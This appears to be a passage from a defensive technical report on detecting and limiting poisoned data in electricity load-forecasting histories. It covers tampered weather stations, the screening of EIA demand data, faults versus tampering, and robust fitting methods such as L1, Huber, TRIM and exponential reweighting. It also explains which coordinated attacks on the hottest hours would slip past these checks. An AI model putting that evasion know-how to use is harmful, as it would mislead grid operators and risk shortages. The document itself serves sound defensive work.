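A utility should also check official stations, because the tampering in Colorado and the suspected tampering in Paris both involved them. Stations whose past readings have moved together make better comparisons than stations that are merely close. Bedford, Massachusetts, is 15 miles from Boston, but their temperatures can differ by as much as 30 °F, according to ISO New England's 2023 article. Even when stations' past readings have moved together, a real storm can make them differ for an hour or two.

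### Private weather stations

The Weather Company, which supplies forecasts and runs weather.com, takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal stations as well as government observations. Under a 2026 agreement, it screens the observations used to settle bets on Kalshi. It compares them with nearby stations and weather-model analysis to remove implausible values. Claims Journal gives no error rates for this screening.

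Two open-source programs carry out similar checks on crowdsourced temperatures. CrowdQC+ looks for stations with identical coordinates, values far from the rest of the network, and readings that do not rise and fall with the others. Titan, from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, offers range checks and several comparisons with neighbouring stations. These checks suit the common faults of private sensors, such as a thermometer placed indoors or in direct sun, which mostly occur independently. But an attacker who registers many imaginary stations can make their readings agree with one another. A utility should therefore limit the combined weight of stations that share an owner, an account or a recent start date, and test its checks with groups of false stations as well as single ones.

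### Checking temperatures against the utility's own load

A utility can also check temperature data against its customers' demand, which responds to the real temperature. The weather vendor lacks this evidence. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020), in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, use local loads to find false temperatures. They note that many power companies fully trust the quality-controlled data they buy, although such data can still have many defects.

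*A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection* (Sobhani, 2017) uses regression to estimate each hour's temperature from the calendar, the load in that hour and the loads in the three hours before and after. Demand rises in both hot and cold weather, so the same load can occur at two different temperatures. To handle this, the method has separate equations for the warm and cold parts of the range, and picks one by month and hour. The method flags an hour when the gap between the recorded and estimated temperatures is more than one standard deviation above the average gap.

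To test the method, Sobhani took public data from a 2014 forecasting competition, raised a random share of the 2008 and 2009 temperatures by a fixed percentage, and forecast 2010 loads. The table shows four of the 32 combinations, including the mildest and the most severe.

| Share of hours altered | Increase in °F reading | Altered hours missed | MAPE without cleaning | MAPE after removing flagged hours |
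|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6.07% | 6.06% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 7.49% | 6.12% |
| 40% | 5% | 83% | 6.69% | 6.49% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | 10.63% | 8.24% |

Cleaning reduced the forecast error in all 32 combinations, and the method flagged at most 6% of the genuine hours. It is much worse at detecting small changes. When temperatures were raised by 5%, it missed about four in five of the altered hours. An increase of 5% turns 80 °F into 84 °F, a change as large as those in Chen and Tan's main test. The method's temperature estimates were off by 2.4 °F on average, so a 4 °F change is hard to tell from ordinary error.

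Results on unaltered New England data were mixed. Sobhani paired each of eight load zones with each of seven weather stations, trained on data from 2014 and 2015, and forecast 2016. By Sobhani's count, removing the flagged hours lowered the MAPE in 32 of the 56 pairs. The error changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all but one pair. The temperature estimates were worse here, with average errors from 4.0 °F to 7.1 °F. But the check found stretches in which a station repeated the same temperature for several hours, which suggests a fault or a badly filled gap.

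The method always flags the hours that fit worst, and some of those may be accurate records of rare conditions, so a flag is a reason to check the original record rather than proof of an error. The method would miss a constant bias, because if a station reads 2 °F too high for years, the regression is fitted to the shifted readings. It would also miss an attack that changes temperature and load together. Sobhani's later dissertation compares weather data with several load zones, which should make such an attack harder because the attacker would have to alter the loads of every zone in the comparison.

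### Solar estimates and outside load data

Outside data can change the load history. Rooftop solar panels lower the demand that a grid operator measures, and in 2023 ISO New England had real-time data on only about 600 MW of its more than 6,500 MW of solar capacity. In one method, which Knowland calls reconstitution, the operator adds estimated past solar output back to the measured load, trains the model on the total, and later subtracts the solar forecast from the model's load forecast.

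Suppose the measured load at noon is 12,000 MW and solar panels supply 4,000 MW. If the solar history is 10% too high, the model learns a total demand of 16,400 MW instead of 16,000. The load forecast is this total minus the solar forecast, so if the solar forecast is also 10% too high, the errors cancel and the result is 12,000 MW. When the operator switches to an accurate solar forecast, the load forecast becomes 400 MW too high. The utility might then blame the new supplier, although the error is in the old solar history. The utility should therefore test any change of solar data through every step up to the load forecast. ISO New England blends four solar forecasts, which limits the effect of one bad forecast but does not correct the history.

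Public and purchased load datasets have similar problems. A small utility may use another region's loads to build its first forecaster, and a vendor may sell a table that combines many utilities' data. A matching hash does not show that the loads are accurate, so the buyer should also compare the annual total and the highest loads with the source utility's reports. The buyer should ask how the publisher filled gaps and adjusted for daylight saving time and, where possible, train with and without the outside data and test both models on trusted local hours.

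### Pretrained time-series models

A utility cannot inspect all the data behind a pretrained forecaster, such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM. It can ask for a list of the datasets, keep a hashed copy of the exact model file, and test the model on data from the utility's own hottest and coldest days. Those days should be later than the developer's last training data. Otherwise, the model may score well because it was trained on the same public load data used in the test.

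A hosted model adds another risk, because the supplier can replace it without the utility knowing. To detect this, the utility can submit the same few hundred inputs every week. If the model normally gives the same output for the same input, a different output means that the supplier has changed something, though these tests may still miss a backdoor.

### Contract terms and acceptance tests

The North American security standard for grid suppliers usually does not reach a weather-data vendor, so a utility has to write its requirements into the contract. For a temperature history, useful terms include:

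| Term | Use to the utility |
|---|---|
| The vendor names the original station and network for every series | Shows whether two vendors share a source |
| The vendor delivers raw readings as well as corrected ones, with flags | Separates measurements from estimates |
| The vendor gives notice of moved sensors, changed methods and revised values | Explains sudden shifts and allows retraining |
| The vendor archives forecasts exactly as issued | Prevents later knowledge from improving past forecasts |
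| The vendor reports suspected tampering within a fixed time | Lets the utility quarantine the affected hours |
| The utility may keep a frozen copy after the contract ends | Preserves the evidence if the supplier closes |

The last term matters because a supplier can shut down its data feed, as Dark Sky has done since Chen and Tan took their weather data from it.

Before the utility accepts a delivery, an analyst should check the units, time stamps and missing hours, then compare a sample with the original weather service's records. In a three-year history of 26,280 hours, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a false value if 1% of the hours are false. If an attacker changed only the 50 hottest hours, the chance falls to 44%. The analyst should therefore also check the hours that matter most to the forecast. These should be chosen using the utility's own load or the public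 record, because an attacker who lowered the hottest temperatures would have removed those hours from the top of the vendor's list.

When the vendor sends an updated history, the analyst should compare it with the previous delivery value by value. Weather services correct old readings, so a difference alone is not suspicious, but each one should have a reason. If many corrections fall on hot afternoons and change the readings in the same direction, the utility should not train models on the new version until the vendor or the station's operator has explained them.

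## Telling deliberate corruption from faults, outages and extreme weather

Long load histories contain many unusual stretches, most of which have innocent causes. A feeder's recorded load may fall by a third for a week because its meter failed, because engineers moved some customers to another feeder, or because someone changed the stored values. The right way to handle the data depends partly on which of these happened.

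### Possible causes and the patterns they leave

| Cause | Usual pattern in the load record | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Meter failure | Zeros, a frozen value or a sudden change of scale at one meter | A meter test, or a second meter on the same line |
| Communication loss | A gap or repeated value, often at several meters that share a link | Readings recovered from the devices' memory |
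| Clock error | A normal daily curve, shifted in time | The same curve at the right time in another record |
| Outage | A drop to zero, often with a brief surge when power returns | The outage log |
| Load shedding | A steep drop on many feeders while demand is high | The operator's orders to disconnect customers |
| Network switching | Opposite steps at two substations | The switching log |
| New solar panels | Lower load around midday, mainly on sunny days | Connection records |
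| Storm, heat wave or cold spell | Unusual load across a whole region | Independent weather records |
| Holiday | A weekday that resembles a Sunday | The calendar |
| Tampering | Any of the above | Raw readings that differ from stored ones, or signs of interference at the meter |

An attacker who knows these patterns can imitate them, so the shape of a load curve cannot prove or rule out tampering. Investigators can only use it to decide which other records to check.

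Some errors are obvious from physics alone. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) describes an audit of 1,861 days of data from each of 38 houses. On five dates the recorded sunlight was about 90 kW per square metre, some 60 times the physical maximum, so the researchers treated it as a logger error and interpolated new values. They also found 424 daily readings below 1 kWh in 24 houses. An empty house, a disconnected supply or a failed meter could produce such a reading. The researchers kept these days and flagged them.

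### Errors in the US hourly demand data

Balancing authorities, the organisations that match electricity supply and demand in each area of the US, report hourly demand on Form EIA-930 to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which publishes it. Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, examined four years of these data from 54 balancing authorities. They found that 2.2% of the almost 1.9 million hourly values were missing and about 0.5% were implausible.

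Their eight filters flagged 9,016 reported values. The largest group was 3,861 hours of repeated values, which the filter flags from the third identical hour onwards. Another 1,773 hours were in chaotic stretches, 1,212 were single-hour spikes and 863 were zero or negative. The researchers had already excluded two small balancing authorities because their data were too irregular. At one, the same value sometimes repeated for hundreds of hours.

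These filters look for breaks in the normal pattern, so they offer little protection against careful poisoning. If someone raised every load by 5%, the daily curve would keep its shape and all eight filters would pass it. The filters can also miss crude errors. Obika, Cole and Rivers (2026) applied the same screening to data from 2016 to 2023 in *Estimated hourly electricity demand profiles for each county*, and later noticed by eye that NorthWestern's load was unexpectedly high from May 14 to 23, 2021. They could not trace this to extreme weather and replaced the values without establishing the cause.

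The filters also flagged some genuine loads. When Ruggles and colleagues screened the repaired data again, they found 11 hours in which the replacement was almost identical to the original value. In each case, a large and rapid change in the weather had made a genuine peak or trough look wrong. The filters may have flagged more genuine loads than this, because the test detects only those that the repair happened to reproduce.

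EIA itself is more cautious. It replaces a value in its regional totals only if the value is missing, negative, zero or at least 1.5 times the highest demand previously reported. Ruggles and colleagues explain that rare peaks strongly influence which power plants a system needs, so wrongly removing one could be a serious mistake. But the rule also accepts a wide range of false values: if a system's previous peak was 1,000 MW, anything from 1 to 1,499 MW passes.

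Clock errors can last much longer than a spike. EIA (2016) warned that mistakes around daylight saving time could shift a balancing authority's reports by an hour for days or months.

Ruggles and colleagues estimated a replacement for each flagged value from the neighbouring hours, the usual demand for that time of year and the demand of other balancing authorities in the same hour. When they hid plausible values and estimated them the same way, the average error was 3.5%. *Timeseries Imputation*, by Catalyst Cooperative, a group that prepares public energy data, describes a more recent repair of the same data. This repair uses the same filters but a different estimation method, and its average error for balancing authorities is 2–3%. The group publishes the original values beside the repaired ones, with a code giving the reason for each replacement, so an analyst can reverse a repair that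 later proves wrong.

### Load records from the February 2021 winter storm

A forecasting model can learn something false even from accurate measurements. During the winter storm of February 2021, so many power plants failed that grid operators in Texas and neighbouring states had to disconnect customers. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) puts the total load disconnected at 23,418 MW, the largest controlled disconnection in US history. In Texas alone, the disconnected load ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 MW on February 15 and 16, or 14% to 28% of ERCOT's peak load, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

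Suppose that during extreme cold, customers would have used 70,000 MW in a given hour, but the operator had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand. The meters correctly record 50,000 MW. A model trained on that value learns that demand falls in extreme cold, the same error an attacker would try to introduce to cause winter shortages. If the analyst deletes the hour instead, the model loses one of its few examples of such cold.

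Obika and colleagues therefore estimated what the load would have been. They used a federal log of major disturbances to find the affected hours, and fitted a regression between day-ahead forecasts and actual loads in normal hours. For each affected hour, they kept the larger of the recorded load and the regression's estimate. This method depends on sound forecasts. If a poisoned model had produced them, the repair would copy the model's bias into the load history.

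The log gave start and end times without time zones, so the researchers had to infer from other reports that the times were local. Fallen power lines also cut off customers during the storm, so orders to disconnect load explain only part of the drop.

One repair created a new error. Where no forecasts were available, Obika and colleagues estimated the missing load from other areas, which gave a peak of 36 GW on February 16 for the southern part of the MISO grid. MISO's own estimate of the month's peak without load management was 31 GW, so the researchers replaced that day's values with the average of the days before and after. Analysts should check repaired extremes as carefully as recorded ones.

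A simpler method can work for a short local outage. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025), a study of university campuses, replaces zero readings from outages of more than an hour with the previous day's loads, scaled to match demand just before and after the outage.

### The order of inquiry

Suppose a feeder's stored load falls from 9 to 6 MW for a week in July. The analyst should first check an independent measurement, such as the meter on the substation transformer. If the transformer's load also fell by 3 MW, the change was probably real, and the likely explanations are switching, an outage or lower demand. If the transformer's load did not fall, the stored feeder load is probably false, and the analyst should look for a failed meter or an edit to the stored data.

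If there is no second meter, operators can check readings against an independent estimate. *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection* (Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2024) compares the measured load at 180 substations of the Dutch network company Alliander with a "bottom-up" load, built from the meters and typical consumption profiles of the customers each substation supplies. Weather affects both loads, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the ordinary variation and makes measurement errors and switching easier to see. Errors in the bottom-up load usually come from incorrect records of which customers are connected.

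A comparison of a transformer's reading with its customers' readings should detect differences in either direction. The test in *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) raises an alarm only when the unexplained energy at a transformer exceeds a margin of error. This works for detecting theft, but it would miss an attacker who raised the customers' readings to inflate a forecast.

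The next check is against the outage, switching and maintenance logs. If engineers moved 3 MW of customers to another feeder, the log should show when, and the other feeder's load should have risen by about 3 MW. Such events can account for much of the abnormal data in a load history. In the Dutch data, only 12 of the 1,477 labelled events lasted 42 days or longer, but those 12 produced more than 40% of the abnormal readings. Without filtering, the worst estimate of a substation's maximum load was 300% too high.

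The analyst then checks whether readings from neighbouring feeders changed at the same time. If readings fell on every feeder in the area on the same days, mild weather or a holiday is a more likely cause than a fault at one meter. But this agreement is weaker evidence if the feeders share a data path.

A mismatch between neighbours' figures does not prove deliberate corruption either. Two balancing authorities that share a power line should report the same flow across it. According to EIA, MISO's figures consistently differed from those of 10 of its 11 neighbours in 2016 because MISO was not reporting the values that neighbours agree on by the next business day. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930* notes that such mismatches still occur.

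If the change remains unexplained, the analyst should check the edit history for late entries and bulk changes, and compare the raw readings with the stored ones. The analyst should consider who gains only after these checks, because almost any error benefits someone. For example, a faulty meter that records too little saves the customer money even if the customer never touched it.

These steps do not always identify the cause. Bouman and colleagues found a period at one substation that looked like a switching event, but the measured and bottom-up loads were not enough to tell whether it was one. They concluded that their method needed more information about the network. In such cases, an analyst should record the cause as unknown, because calling it a fault would end the investigation too early.

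### Locating tampered meters from the feeder

If the feeder meter's readings don't match those of the customers' meters, the utility still has to find out which customers' readings are wrong. Tang, Ten and Schneider (2019), in *Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections*, propose moving parts of the network from one feeder to another to see whether the discrepancy moves with them.

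The study's example has two feeders and six groups of customers. An alarm on feeder 2 leaves three groups under suspicion, numbered 5, 6 and 7. The operator connects the two feeders so that nobody loses power, and isolates group 6, which has its own generator. Group 7 stays on feeder 2, while group 5 moves to feeder 1. If feeder 2 still shows a discrepancy, the false readings are in group 7. If the discrepancy has moved to feeder 1, they are in group 5, and if both feeders look normal, they are in group 6. The utility then examines individual customers in that group, starting with those whose past readings were most often anomalous.

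Tang and colleagues describe the procedure as preliminary. They tested it only on this small virtual network, with a randomly generated alarm, and report no detection rate. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the feeder meters. Because switching is costly, the procedure starts only when the discrepancy exceeds 20% of normal consumption. A faulty update that made every household meter record 10% too little would not trigger it.

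The procedure needs a live network, but an analyst can apply the same idea to old data by using past switching. Suppose feeder A has 300 kWh of unexplained energy a day. The operator moves 40 homes to feeder B for a week of maintenance, and the unexplained energy moves with them. The false readings then probably come from those homes. This narrows the search, but a broken meter would produce the same result as a tampered one.

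### Why most flags are false

Faults are probably far more common than tampering, so even a good test's results are hard to interpret. Suppose a utility has anomalous readings from 100 tampered meters and 10,000 faulty ones, and a test for tampering flags 90% of the tampered meters and 5% of the faulty ones. It would flag 90 tampered meters and 500 faulty ones, so about 15% of the flagged meters would be tampered with.

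| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Faulty | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

Only 90 of the 590 flags are right, or about 15%. If there were 10 tampered meters instead of 100, the test would find nine and still flag 500 faulty meters, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. To make half the flags right with 100 tampered meters, the utility would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.9%.

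A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, a second check of the 590 flagged meters would flag 81 tampered and 25 faulty ones, so 76% of the remaining flags would be right. Two programs that analyse the same consumption curve would probably make many of the same mistakes. Inspecting the meter's seal gives more independent evidence.

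The calculation also covers only meters that already look anomalous, so it misses tampering that keeps readings within the normal range. Nobody has publicly confirmed a poisoned grid training set, so a utility has no measured rate of poisoning to use in the calculation.

### Classifiers that separate attacks from faults

Some researchers train models to distinguish attacks from faults. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, the best of which reached an accuracy of 99.88%. The researchers simulated a small grid with solar panels and a battery, and recorded its voltages and currents 4,800 times a second for 22 seconds. The record contained 11 kinds of short circuit and six attacks, each lasting half a second. The attacks changed the scaling of a measuring device or falsified its GPS time.

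That accuracy is weak evidence that the method would work in the field. Each attack and fault occurred once in the record, and the researchers trained on a random 80% of the samples and tested on the rest. A half-second event contains 2,400 samples, so almost every test sample was a fraction of a millisecond from a training sample of the same event. A model could score well by recognising the event, without learning what attacks have in common.

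The researchers also ran the models on a separate six-second record with five events, letting a model abstain when its confidence was below 60%. The random forest classified only 49% of the record, and extra trees, a related method, classified 11%. The best neural network classified 98.8% of the record, and correctly classified 99.7% of the anomalous samples on which it did not abstain. This is a better test, but it still covers only five events, all of types that the models had trained on. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that offline accuracy is not a reliable guide to readiness for the field.

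Their results apply even less to a load history. A data historian that stores hourly averages does not keep the fast waveforms these models rely on. An attacker might also lower the recorded load by 5% on hot afternoons, which resembles none of the simulated attacks.

Comparing copies of the same value is more promising. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that classifiers based on measurements alone are limited by a shortage of real incidents and are hard to explain. Their method, for systems that control solar panels and batteries, compares the value at the field device with those in the network message and the application's log. It also traces how the program uses that value.

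In one test, the device measured 1,156,740, but the message and the log contained 1,430,308, so the analyst correctly concluded that someone had sent false data. In another, the device, message and log all had the same abnormal value, 1,972,302, and the program handled it normally, which correctly pointed to a fault. In two further tests, the method identified attacks on the program's memory because a later calculation gave an unexpected result.

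The method failed in the fifth test, in which the equipment had a real fault and an attacker had also slightly altered the message. The analyst correctly detected the tampering but blamed the whole incident on false data, and so would have missed the fault. The method could also mistake tampering for a fault if someone altered a device's firmware or scaling factor, because all the copies would then contain the same false value.

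Five case studies are too few to establish an error rate, and Ahsan and colleagues have not yet built a larger benchmark. But a utility can already apply the central comparison to its training history by checking the readings in a relay's memory against those in the historian and the training table.

### Keeping or deleting a suspect extreme

When the cause is uncertain, the utility has to weigh the risk of keeping a false record against the risk of discarding a true one. Suppose a history contains loads of 100, 110, 120 and 130 MW at 20, 25, 30 and 35 °C, and one suspect load at 40 °C. A straight line fitted without the suspect record forecasts 140 MW at 40 °C. The table shows what happens if the suspect load is unusually high or low. The costs use the invented figures from the earlier dispatch example: 10 MW of reserve, $20 for each megawatt-hour of unneeded generation and $5,000 for each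 megawatt-hour that customers go without.

| Suspect load | Truth | True load at 40 °C | Forecast and hourly cost if kept | Forecast and hourly cost if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 MW | Genuine heat wave | 155 MW | 149 MW, $0 | 140 MW, $25,000 |
| 155 MW | False record | 140 MW | 149 MW, $180 | 140 MW, $0 |
| 110 MW | Genuine drop in demand | 110 MW | 122 MW, $240 | 140 MW, $600 |
| 110 MW | False record | 140 MW | 122 MW, $40,000 | 140 MW, $0 |

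With these costs, the utility should discard the high load only if it is more than 99% sure the record is false, but it should discard the low one if there is even a 1% chance that it is false. It therefore should not filter high and low outliers by the same rule.

An attacker who knew that the utility kept high loads could add false ones to make it buy or build unnecessary generation. The rule may also exclude a genuine drop that is permanent, for example because a factory closed. The utility should therefore keep the excluded record in its archive and check it again after more hot days. It can also give a doubtful record less weight instead of deleting it or keeping it at full weight, which robust fitting does automatically.

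### When the cause does not matter

A false record can bias a model whatever its cause, as *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) notes of anomalous meter data in general. If the device's memory still holds the raw reading and an independent meter supports it, the utility should restore that reading, whether a script or an intruder replaced it. The utility can also replace physically impossible values and fill short gaps without knowing the cause. In *Calculating Great Britains half-hourly electrical demand from publicly available data* (2020), the researchers marked errors by eye and interpolated them all the same way. The longest run of errors was nine records, and they warn that the method would be far less suitable for much longer gaps.

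The cause matters when a reading is accurate but unusual. Load shedding calls for an estimate of the unserved demand, while readings from a cold spell should stay as recorded. New solar panels permanently lower the midday load, so "repairing" those readings would make forecasts too high.

The cause also matters for unflagged records. A failed meter usually affects one series until a technician replaces it. Someone with a historian password could have changed any series that the account can write to, including values that look normal. The utility can repair obvious errors before it knows the cause, but it should save the original values and logs first. It should also treat the rest of that account's data as suspect until it has ruled out tampering.

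## Cleaning a load history and fitting a model that tolerates what is missed

Even after a utility has checked its meters, weather data and edit logs, its load history will contain some suspicious records and probably some unnoticed false ones. Sanitization removes, repairs or down-weights the suspicious records. Robust regression limits the influence of any record far from the rest, so it can also reduce the harm from false records that passed every check.

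### Deleting, replacing or giving less weight

The five-record history used earlier to estimate damage shows how these choices differ. The true loads are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 MW at 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 °C, but an attacker has cut the last one to 104 MW. The analyst suspects that record and fits a straight line by least squares.

| Treatment of the suspect load | Forecast for 35 °C |
|---|---|
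| Keep it | 114.4 MW |
| Replace it with 120 MW, the load of the nearest remaining day | 124.0 MW |
| Keep it with a weight of 0.1 | 126.6 MW |
| Delete it | 130.0 MW |

Deletion gives the right answer here because the other four loads lie exactly on a line. In a real history, deletion would leave the model with no example above 30 °C, where demand may not keep rising at the same rate. Replacement keeps the series complete, but the model then treats an estimate as a measurement. A lower weight suits a record that the analyst doubts but cannot disprove. Fitting the model then means minimizing Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², where wᵢ is the weight of record i, yᵢ is its recorded load and f(xᵢ) is the load the model predicts for it.

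Lowering the weight of suspect rows works less well when past loads are also inputs. If a forecaster uses the load one hour, one day and one week earlier, each stored load appears in four training rows, once as the value to predict and three times as an input. Lowering the weight of the row where it is the value to predict leaves the other three unchanged. If a network uses the previous 168 hours to predict the next one, deleting a single hour makes 169 training examples unusable. For such models the analyst usually has to replace the value with an estimate, and can then leave out the one example where that estimate is the value to predict.

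### Screening by residuals

A residual is the difference between a recorded load and the model's value for it, rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ). To screen a history, the analyst fits a model, calculates the residuals and finds their median m. The next step is to find the median distance of the residuals from m, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. A common rule flags record i if

|rᵢ − m| > 3 × 1.48 × MAD

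The factor 1.48 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when errors follow a normal distribution. The analyst then treats the flagged records, refits the model and may repeat the process.

This rule fails on the five-record history if the first fit uses least squares. The residuals are −5.2, 0, 5.2, 10.4 and −10.4 MW, so the MAD is 5.2 MW, the limit is 23 MW and the rule flags nothing. A stricter limit of 10 MW would flag both the false load and the genuine 30 °C load, because the false load has shifted the fitted line towards it. Screening therefore needs a first fit that false records cannot easily shift.

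### Least absolute error, Huber loss and reweighting

Least absolute error, or L1 regression, minimizes Σ|rᵢ| instead of the sum of squares. On the history with one false load, the true line has a total absolute error of 26 MW, all from the false record, compared with 31.2 MW for the least-squares line. L1 therefore keeps the true line and forecasts 130 MW. It would do so even if the attacker had cut the last load to zero, because moving the line towards the false record would add more error on the genuine records than it removed from the false one. After this fit, the false record is easy to screen out because its residual is −26 MW and the other four are zero.

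Huber loss is a compromise between the two. It treats small residuals as least squares does and large ones as L1 does:

loss(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c

A record farther than c from the line pulls on it no harder than a record at distance c. With c = 4 MW, the forecast for 35 °C is 124 MW. Each additional megawatt of c lowers the forecast by 1.5 MW until c reaches 10.4 MW, where it matches the least-squares forecast. Jiao and colleagues adapted Huber's method for load forecasting, and in their simulations their version did better than the classic one in various settings.

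Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) reaches similar results through repeated weighted fits. The analyst first fits the model with equal weights, then calculates each record's weight from its residual and refits, repeating these last two steps until the parameters stop changing. The weight min(1, c/|r|) gives the Huber fit. The stricter bisquare weight is (1 − (r/k)²)² for residuals smaller than a cut-off k and zero for the rest, so it can exclude a record completely. Its result depends more on the starting fit. In the five-record history, the genuine 30 °C load and the false 35 °C load are equally far from the first line, so both get the same weight in the next round.

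### Two false loads on the hottest days

L1 fitting can fail when false records are consistent with each other. Suppose the attacker cuts both the 30 and 35 °C loads by 20%, to 96 and 104 MW. The true line now has a total absolute error of 24 + 26 = 50 MW. A line from 90 MW at 15 °C to 104 MW at 35 °C misses the three loads in between by 6.5, 13 and 4.5 MW, a total of only 24 MW, so L1 fitting rejects the true line. Other lines tie with this one, but they all forecast 104 MW at 35 °C, which is slightly worse than the least-squares forecast of 104.8 MW.

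The position of the false records matters as much as their number. If the attacker instead cuts the 20 and 30 °C loads by 20%, the true line has a total error of 44 MW, less than any other line, so the L1 fit is still the true line. Two false loads at the hot end do shift the fit, because the history has no records at higher temperatures to offset them.

Suppose an attacker lowers the recorded load in 30 of the 50 hottest hours of a three-year history. The poisoning rate is about 0.1%, but most of the data on extreme heat is now false. Forecasting models often fit a curved response to temperature, with different curves for each hour and month, so whether most of the hot-hour data is correct can matter more than whether most of the whole history is. *Forecasting* adds that skilled attackers coordinate their changes to avoid notable variations in the historical pattern. For the hottest and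 coldest hours, a utility therefore needs both a robust fit and independent measurements, such as market settlement data.

### Trimmed fitting

Trimmed fitting leaves out the records that fit worst. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed a version called TRIM for poisoned linear regression. The user states how many records are probably false. The program then:

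1. fits the model to a random subset that leaves out that many records,
2. calculates the residuals of all the records,
3. keeps the records with the smallest residuals, again leaving out the stated number,
4. refits the model and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

Trimmed fitting searches for the subset of records that a model can fit best. In the five-record history with two false loads, that subset is the three genuine records, which lie exactly on the true line. The table compares the methods, assuming that trimmed fitting finds the best subset and that the analyst knows how many records to leave out.

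| Method | Forecast for 35 °C with one false load | With two false loads |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 114.4 MW | 104.8 MW |
| Huber loss, c = 4 MW | 124.0 MW | 103.9 MW |
| L1 | 130.0 MW | 104.0 MW |
| Trimmed fitting | 130.0 MW | 130.0 MW |

Neither assumption is safe. Suppose one load is false and the program starts from the 15, 20, 25 and 35 °C records. The first line it fits misses the genuine 30 °C load by 14.9 MW and the false load by only 4.5 MW, so the program leaves out the genuine record again, stops, and forecasts 108.5 MW. Running it from many random starts and keeping the result with the smallest error would solve this problem.

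A wrong guess about the number of false records is harder to fix. If two loads are false and the analyst assumes one, the best subset leaves out the genuine 25 °C load, and the forecast is 102.3 MW, worse than with no defence. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) also found that TRIM's results depend on this estimate, in experiments that supplied it with values from 0% to 10%. An estimate that was too low left poisoned records in, while one that was too high removed genuine records and could also increase the error.

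Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on health, loan and house-price data, with optimized false records making up 4% to 20% of the training set. TRIM's mean squared error (MSE) stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Huber regression was much less reliable. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error of an undefended model by 60, and the error with Huber regression was more than three times larger than that. The false records resembled genuine ones, so a method that looks for outliers could detect few of them.

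TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee. Let n be the number of genuine records, p the number that the attacker adds, and α = p/n, with α below 1. If the program finds the best subset, then for ordinary least squares

MSE on at least (1 − α)n genuine records ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × MSE of the clean model on its own training data

With α = 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times the clean error. But the guarantee can leave out a fifth of the genuine records, and in a load history these could include every hot afternoon. It also assumes that the attacker adds records, whereas an attacker who overwrites old loads also destroys genuine records.

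### Weights that fall exponentially

In 2019, Luo and colleagues proposed L1 regression and IRLS for poisoned load histories. Neither could forecast accurately under large attacks, especially when these altered more than 40% of the loads. Their 2022 model starts from an L1 fit but uses it only to calculate weights. If γᵢ is the absolute residual of record i, γ̃ is the median of these residuals, and MED is the median of |γᵢ − γ̃|, the weight is

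βᵢ = exp(−|γᵢ − γ̃| / MED)

Suppose five records have absolute residuals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 MW. The median is 3 MW and MED is 1 MW, so the weights are 0.14, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and practically zero. The record 40 MW from the line therefore has almost no influence on the fit. The record that fits best, only 1 MW from the line, also gets a low weight of 0.14, because the weights depend on distance from the median residual rather than from zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine records may get low weights.

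The second step fits a support vector model with these weights. It ignores errors within a set margin and penalizes larger ones in proportion to their size beyond the margin, multiplied by βᵢ. The model predicts load from the inputs and their squares, so it doesn't need the usual kernel function, which is slow to tune. Another term, also weighted, penalizes steep surfaces.

A mistake in the L1 fit also distorts the weights. In the example with two false loads, the L1 line from 90 to 104 MW has absolute residuals of 0, 6.5, 13, 4.5 and 0 MW, which give weights of 0.37, 0.64, 0.15, 1 and 0.37. The false 30 °C load gets the highest weight, and the genuine 25 °C load gets the lowest.

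### Results on two load histories

In the GEFCom2012 tests described earlier, Luo and colleagues gave all their models the same inputs. These are some of the MAPE figures for the total load of all zones:

| Share altered | Average change | Linear regression | IRLS | L1 | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.22% | 5.30% | 5.33% | 5.38% |
| 5% | +200% | 9.96% | 5.29% | 5.27% | 5.24% |
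| 40% | +75% | 27.50% | 5.24% | 5.50% | 5.31% |
| 40% | −60% | 24.59% | 23.88% | 8.15% | 6.23% |
| 50% | +75% | 35.01% | 28.22% | 9.63% | 5.84% |
| 70% | +50% | 32.52% | 29.19% | 20.56% | 9.58% |
| 90% | +50% | 41.98% | 40.97% | 39.62% | 32.14% |
| All | +15% | 12.80% | 12.72% | 12.63% | 11.31% |

All three robust methods remove almost all the damage when only 5% of the loads are false, so L1 may be enough for a utility that expects limited tampering. When every load is altered, none of the methods helps much, because the history contains no genuine loads to recover.

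The two rows at 40% show that the outcome depends on more than the share of false loads. IRLS coped with changes that averaged +75% and varied widely from one load to the next, but it failed when the attack cut each altered load by the same 60%. Identical cuts form a second consistent pattern in the history, much like the two hot afternoons in the example.

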